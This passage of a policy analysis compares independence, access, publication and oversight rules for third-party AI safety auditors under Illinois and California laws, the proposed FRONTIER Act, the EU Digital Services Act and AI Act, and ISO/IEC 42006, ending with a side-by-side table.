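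Illinois's rules are less strict for the auditor's staff than for the auditing firm. The report must list everyone involved in the audit and any conflicts of interest they have, so an engineer who owned shares in the developer could stay on the team if the report disclosed the shares, whereas the SEC's ban would exclude her.

California legislators weakened the rule on financial dependence when they amended SB 813. An earlier version of the bill defined an IVO as having no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the party it assesses. The marked-up text that CalMatters reproduces shows that legislators removed the word "financial" and moved the rest from the definition to a list of criteria for the agency to consider.

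One likely reason is that almost any assessor paid by developers depends on them financially, so a strict reading could have excluded nearly all paid assessors. But the final text could allow the agency to designate an assessor that earns 90% of its income from one developer, if the agency believes the relationship does not affect the assessor's judgment. A cap on the share of income from any one client would have limited dependence while still letting developers pay assessors.

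The FRONTIER Act uses stricter language. The Commerce Department could license an IVO only after finding that it had demonstrated its "independence from the artificial intelligence industry". Regulators would have to decide what that means for an organisation whose clients all belong to the industry. Very few companies pass the $5 billion and $10 billion thresholds, so an IVO that worked only for them would depend heavily on each. The bill would require Congress's audit agency to report every year on whether IVOs were really independent and what threatened their independence.

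### Auditing one's own work

AB 1405 has the clearest American ban on self-review. A registered auditor may not evaluate anything it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the client, no matter how long ago it did the work.

The rule covers work done "for the auditee", so a consultancy that built a filter for a developer could not audit that filter. A research group that published a test for anyone to use could probably audit a developer that adopted it, since the group did not design the test for that developer. An assessor that only reported a fault and later checked the developer's repair should also be within the rule.

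The Illinois act has no such ban, so a firm could help write a developer's safety framework and audit compliance with it months later. The firm would have to disclose its staff's conflicts of interest. Someone could also argue that such an audit is not "independent", but the act defines neither "independent" nor "independent audit", so the argument would have to rest on the word's ordinary meaning or on outside auditing standards.

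The Digital Services Act requires that an auditor has not provided non-audit services connected with the matters under audit in the 12 months before the audit begins, and that it promises not to provide them in the 12 months after the audit ends. The ban on later services is unusual and useful, because without it an auditor could be lenient in the hope of winning a consulting contract as soon as the audit was over. However, a consultancy could still return as the auditor 13 months after designing a system that is still in use.

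The AI Act restricts notified bodies more broadly. They may not take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, or do consultancy that could compromise their independence. They must also be independent of the provider's competitors, a tie the American texts do not specifically mention. ISO/IEC 17021-1, and therefore ISO/IEC 42006, bars certifiers from selling consultancy on management systems and sets two years as the normal gap before someone who advised a client can help certify it.

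### Job moves and rotation

California's legislature changed the job-move rules in AB 1405 several times. The bill first barred auditors from accepting a job with a client within 12 months of finishing an audit. A later version also barred an audit if the client had employed the auditor during the previous 12 months. CalMatters reproduces both versions alongside the enacted text, which applies to individuals and is narrower:

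- A person may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit.
- An auditor may not assign someone whom the client employed during the previous 12 months in a role with material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit.

Suppose an evaluator finishes working on a developer's audit on 1 March 2030. The earlier draft would have barred her from joining the developer until 1 March 2031, but the enacted law lets her apply on 2 March 2030. She may not negotiate for a job during the audit, but she can hope for one throughout, and the developer's managers can hint that they value people like her. A longer bar would have weakened the temptation to please the developer, though it would also have discouraged some experts from becoming auditors.

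The 12-month look-back also has a gap, because it doesn't cover an engineer who built a developer's filter and left 13 months ago. The self-review ban may not stop her either, because it applies to work by the registered auditor, which will usually be her new employer. She could therefore audit her own filter unless the general test of independence excluded her. The agency could close this gap with a regulation that treats an individual's past work as the auditor's own.

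Illinois has no rules on job moves between auditors and the developers they audit. METR disclosed that one of its team members had received a job offer from Anthropic. If METR had been conducting an Illinois audit at the time, the act would have required it to disclose the conflict but not to take that person off the work.

Only the Digital Services Act requires rotation, barring an organisation from auditing the same platform for more than ten years in a row. This limit has little effect in the early years. In the earlier example of a client worth $2 million a year, an auditor with nine years left would gain $18 million by staying silent, so silence would be profitable unless the chance of exposure was above 30%. None of the American texts limits how long a firm or lead auditor may audit the same client.

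### Whether any text requires a second reviewer

ISO/IEC 42006 is the only one of these texts that clearly requires someone other than the auditor to make the certification decision, a rule it takes from ISO/IEC 17021-1. It applies to certification of a company's AI management system, meaning its policies and procedures for managing AI. The certifier does not have to establish how the company's models behave, so a certified company could still sell a dangerous model.

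The Illinois act requires only the lead auditor's signature, but it also requires auditors to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". A court might read those words as requiring a second review, as in accounting.

In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually means the AICPA's standards for auditing the accounts of unlisted companies. Even if the Illinois act means those standards, they would not guarantee a second review, because the AICPA's quality standards, like ISQM 1, generally leave the firm to decide which jobs need one. AS 1220 would not require one either, because the PCAOB's standards do not cover AI safety.

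The phrase could also have a looser meaning, since the act concerns safety frameworks rather than financial accounts. A lawyer might then argue that a second review is a "best practice" because serious audit firms use it for their most important work. But an auditor planning a budget in 2028 could just as reasonably conclude that the act does not require one. The equivalent clause in the FRONTIER Act is even vaguer, since it refers to generally accepted "auditing approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods".

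AB 1405 refers to accounting rules more directly. It treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence requirements if they follow California's accountancy law, the AICPA's code of conduct and the AICPA's attestation standards, which cover reports on matters other than accounts. Here too, the accounting firm would normally decide whether a job needs a second reviewer. Other registered auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

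The California agency could require a second reviewer for some auditors without a new law, because AB 1405 lets it adopt further professional standards on independence and conduct. But that power is in a list of requirements that accountants automatically satisfy by following their own profession's rules. A second-reviewer rule adopted under that power might therefore bind a small technical assessor but exempt a Big Four firm.

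The FRONTIER Act comes closer to a back-check. It would let the Commerce Department order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. The bill does not require a different IVO for the repeat, so the department would have to insist on a new team.

The Digital Services Act does not require a second reviewer either. If an accounting firm conducts the audit under international standards, ISQM 1 again leaves it to the firm to decide whether to use one.

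Illinois could require a second signature, from a qualified person outside the audit team, by amending one line in its list of what an audit report must contain. The amendment would also have to give that person access to the working papers and the power to block the report.

### Access, redaction and publication

An Illinois auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer publishes under the act. The FRONTIER Act also gives auditors access to records, personnel and systems, and requires that access to be timely. For example, if a developer's framework forbids release until the head of safety has approved the tests, an auditor with a right to materials can read the approval form, but needs a right to interview staff to ask the head of safety whether anyone pressured her to sign it.

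Illinois lets developers impose security rules that restrict taking notes, copying documents or removing material from the premises. These limits are understandable for model weights and training secrets, but they could make a second review almost impossible, because a reviewer or later inspector needs working papers that show what the team saw. An auditor could reduce the problem by negotiating to keep its papers at the developer's offices in a locked store that only the auditor can open. The FRONTIER Act requires security rules for IVO assessments to be "narrowly tailored". It also requires both the IVO and the developer to keep the supporting material for at least five years.

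The Illinois auditor delivers its finished report to the developer, which must publish a summary and a copy within 30 days. The developer may first remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed. The act gives the auditor no right to object to a redaction, publish its own version or send the report to the state.

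The attorney general can sue a developer for failing to publish a compliant document, and a report with excessive redactions might count as noncompliant. But the act entitles the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency only to a redacted copy, so they may not be able to tell what is missing. The act also exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that its drafters expected the state to obtain some of them.

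Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would send each report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer could not edit the government's copy first. Federal officials could ask for the unredacted report and its supporting material. If the U.S. attorney general or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction in the public version was too broad, the Commerce Department would have 30 days to review it. The report would also have to describe any material limit on the IVO's access.

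AB 1405 requires the audit report to disclose anything in the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in evidence or access. But the auditor gives the report to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it, so people outside the client who need to know about the gaps may never learn of them.

Under the Digital Services Act, the auditor may examine relevant data, enter the platform's premises and ask questions. The platform may not obstruct the auditor or try to unduly influence the result. It must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. It may remove confidential information from the published version, but the European Commission gets the complete report. The EU's code of practice for AI developers covers outside evaluators who test models after release. It asks signatories to give a suitable number of these evaluators free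 access to the most capable versions of their models, and not to take legal action against evaluators who follow agreed rules on safe testing and disclosure.

### Who checks the auditors

Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to get an independent audit, and up to $3 million for each later one. For a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The act does not penalise auditors for careless work, and its ban on misleading statements applies only to developers. It does not set up a register, licence or inspection system for auditors. Other laws, such as those on fraud, might still apply.

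The agency that runs California's registry can remove an auditor from it after giving the auditor notice and a chance to correct the problem. But the agency does not have to inspect auditors. It may investigate when someone reports a violation, but few people are likely to report one. A developer that received a lenient audit has no reason to complain, and outsiders do not see the report. That leaves the auditor's own employees, whom the law sensibly protects from retaliation.

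For licensed accountants, the agency must refer the matter to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures. An accountant who follows the profession's rules also automatically satisfies AB 1405's requirement that the audit team have the specialised expertise the job needs. The AICPA's code requires professional competence, but a board of accountancy may find it hard to judge whether a team knew enough about deceptive behaviour in language models.

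The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards against catastrophe. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

This gives an IVO a strong incentive to report flaws, since it could lose its whole business by staying silent. It also gives an IVO an incentive to list every imaginable flaw, so that it can later say its report mentioned the one that mattered. The test is also vague, because the bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO would have to judge a model's benefits as well as its dangers, and two honest teams could easily disagree. This vagueness would make it harder to revoke a licence without a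 long legal fight.

The bill also protects licensed IVOs from most lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by an IVO's wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, but this version removes liability even for ordinary negligence. The bill's daily fines of up to $1 million apply only to developers, so the main penalty for a careless IVO would be losing its licence. Victims would therefore depend on the Commerce Department's willingness to act.

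### The objection that no accepted standards exist

Critics can fairly object that these laws require auditors to follow standards that nobody has written. If AI auditors have no generally accepted standards, the Illinois clause either means very little or refers to standards meant for financial accounts. California's clause explicitly allows for cases where no appropriate standard is available. Two auditors could then use very different methods and both comply with the law, and a developer could choose the less demanding auditor.

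The usual reply is that there is time to write the standards. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build the expertise the audits will need. California's SB 813 requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies, and it requires the agency to revise its criteria as technology and best practice change. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would give the Commerce Department only 180 days to write the licensing rules and the minimum requirements for assessments.

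Many of the questions in a compliance audit can be answered without new science. If a framework promises a test for biological risk before every release, an auditor can compare the date of the test with the date of the release. An auditor can also check whether the person responsible for safety had the authority the framework gives them. These checks are limited because the developer writes the framework. Illinois requires the developer to describe its approach to a list of topics, such as thresholds and cybersecurity, but does not set a minimum level of safety.

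The objection is therefore much stronger against the adequacy assessments in the FRONTIER Act, which require a judgment on whether safeguards are good enough. It barely applies to rules on independence, because nobody needs an agreed method for measuring deception to establish who owns shares, who designed a filter or when an evaluator applied for a job. Legislators could have included strict rules on all of these in 2026 and left the technical standards for later. Illinois instead referred to auditing standards in general terms and wrote only two firm rules on independence.

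### The texts side by side

The table leaves out the White House accord, which does not specify most of these matters. The FRONTIER Act column describes the Act's licensed IVOs, since its yearly compliance audit closely follows the Illinois requirements. Under AB 1405, licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead of the ones shown. The last column includes the rules that ISO/IEC 42006 takes from ISO/IEC 17021-1.

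| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | FRONTIER Act | Digital Services Act, Article 37 | ISO/IEC 42006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Developer | Client | Client, if it wants an IVO | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Platform | Client |
| Who pays | Developer | Client | Client, at market rates | Not stated; developer hires the IVO | Platform | Client |
| Contingent fees | Banned | No specific ban | Banned | Left to regulations | Banned | General duty of impartiality |
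| Ownership | Banned between developer and auditor; staff conflicts disclosed | Banned if likely to impair independence | Agency considers conflicts | Independence from the AI industry; details left to regulations | No conflicts of interest | General duty of impartiality |
| Self-review | No specific ban | Banned | Agency considers conflicts | Left to regulations | No related services for 12 months before or after | No consultancy |
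| Staff movement | No rule | 12-month look-back; no job-seeking during the audit | No rule | Left to regulations | No rule | Normally two years after advising the client |
| Rotation | None | None | None | None | After ten years | None |
| Second reviewer | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required; government can order a repeat | Not required | Separate person decides |
| Access | Necessary materials; developer can restrict notes and copies | No right; report lists gaps | No right | Records, staff and systems | Data, premises and answers to questions | By contract |
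| Publication | Developer publishes redacted report within 30 days | None required | None required; IVO reports yearly to the state | Government gets report directly; redacted version public within 30 days | Platform publishes redacted report within three months | Certificate status only |
| Oversight of assessors | None | Registry, acting on complaints | Designation, which the agency can suspend | Licence, which the government can revoke | No licensing | Accreditation |
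| Start date | 2028 | 2029 | Criteria due by 2028 | Not law; referred to committees in July 2026 | In force since 2023 | Published in 2025 |
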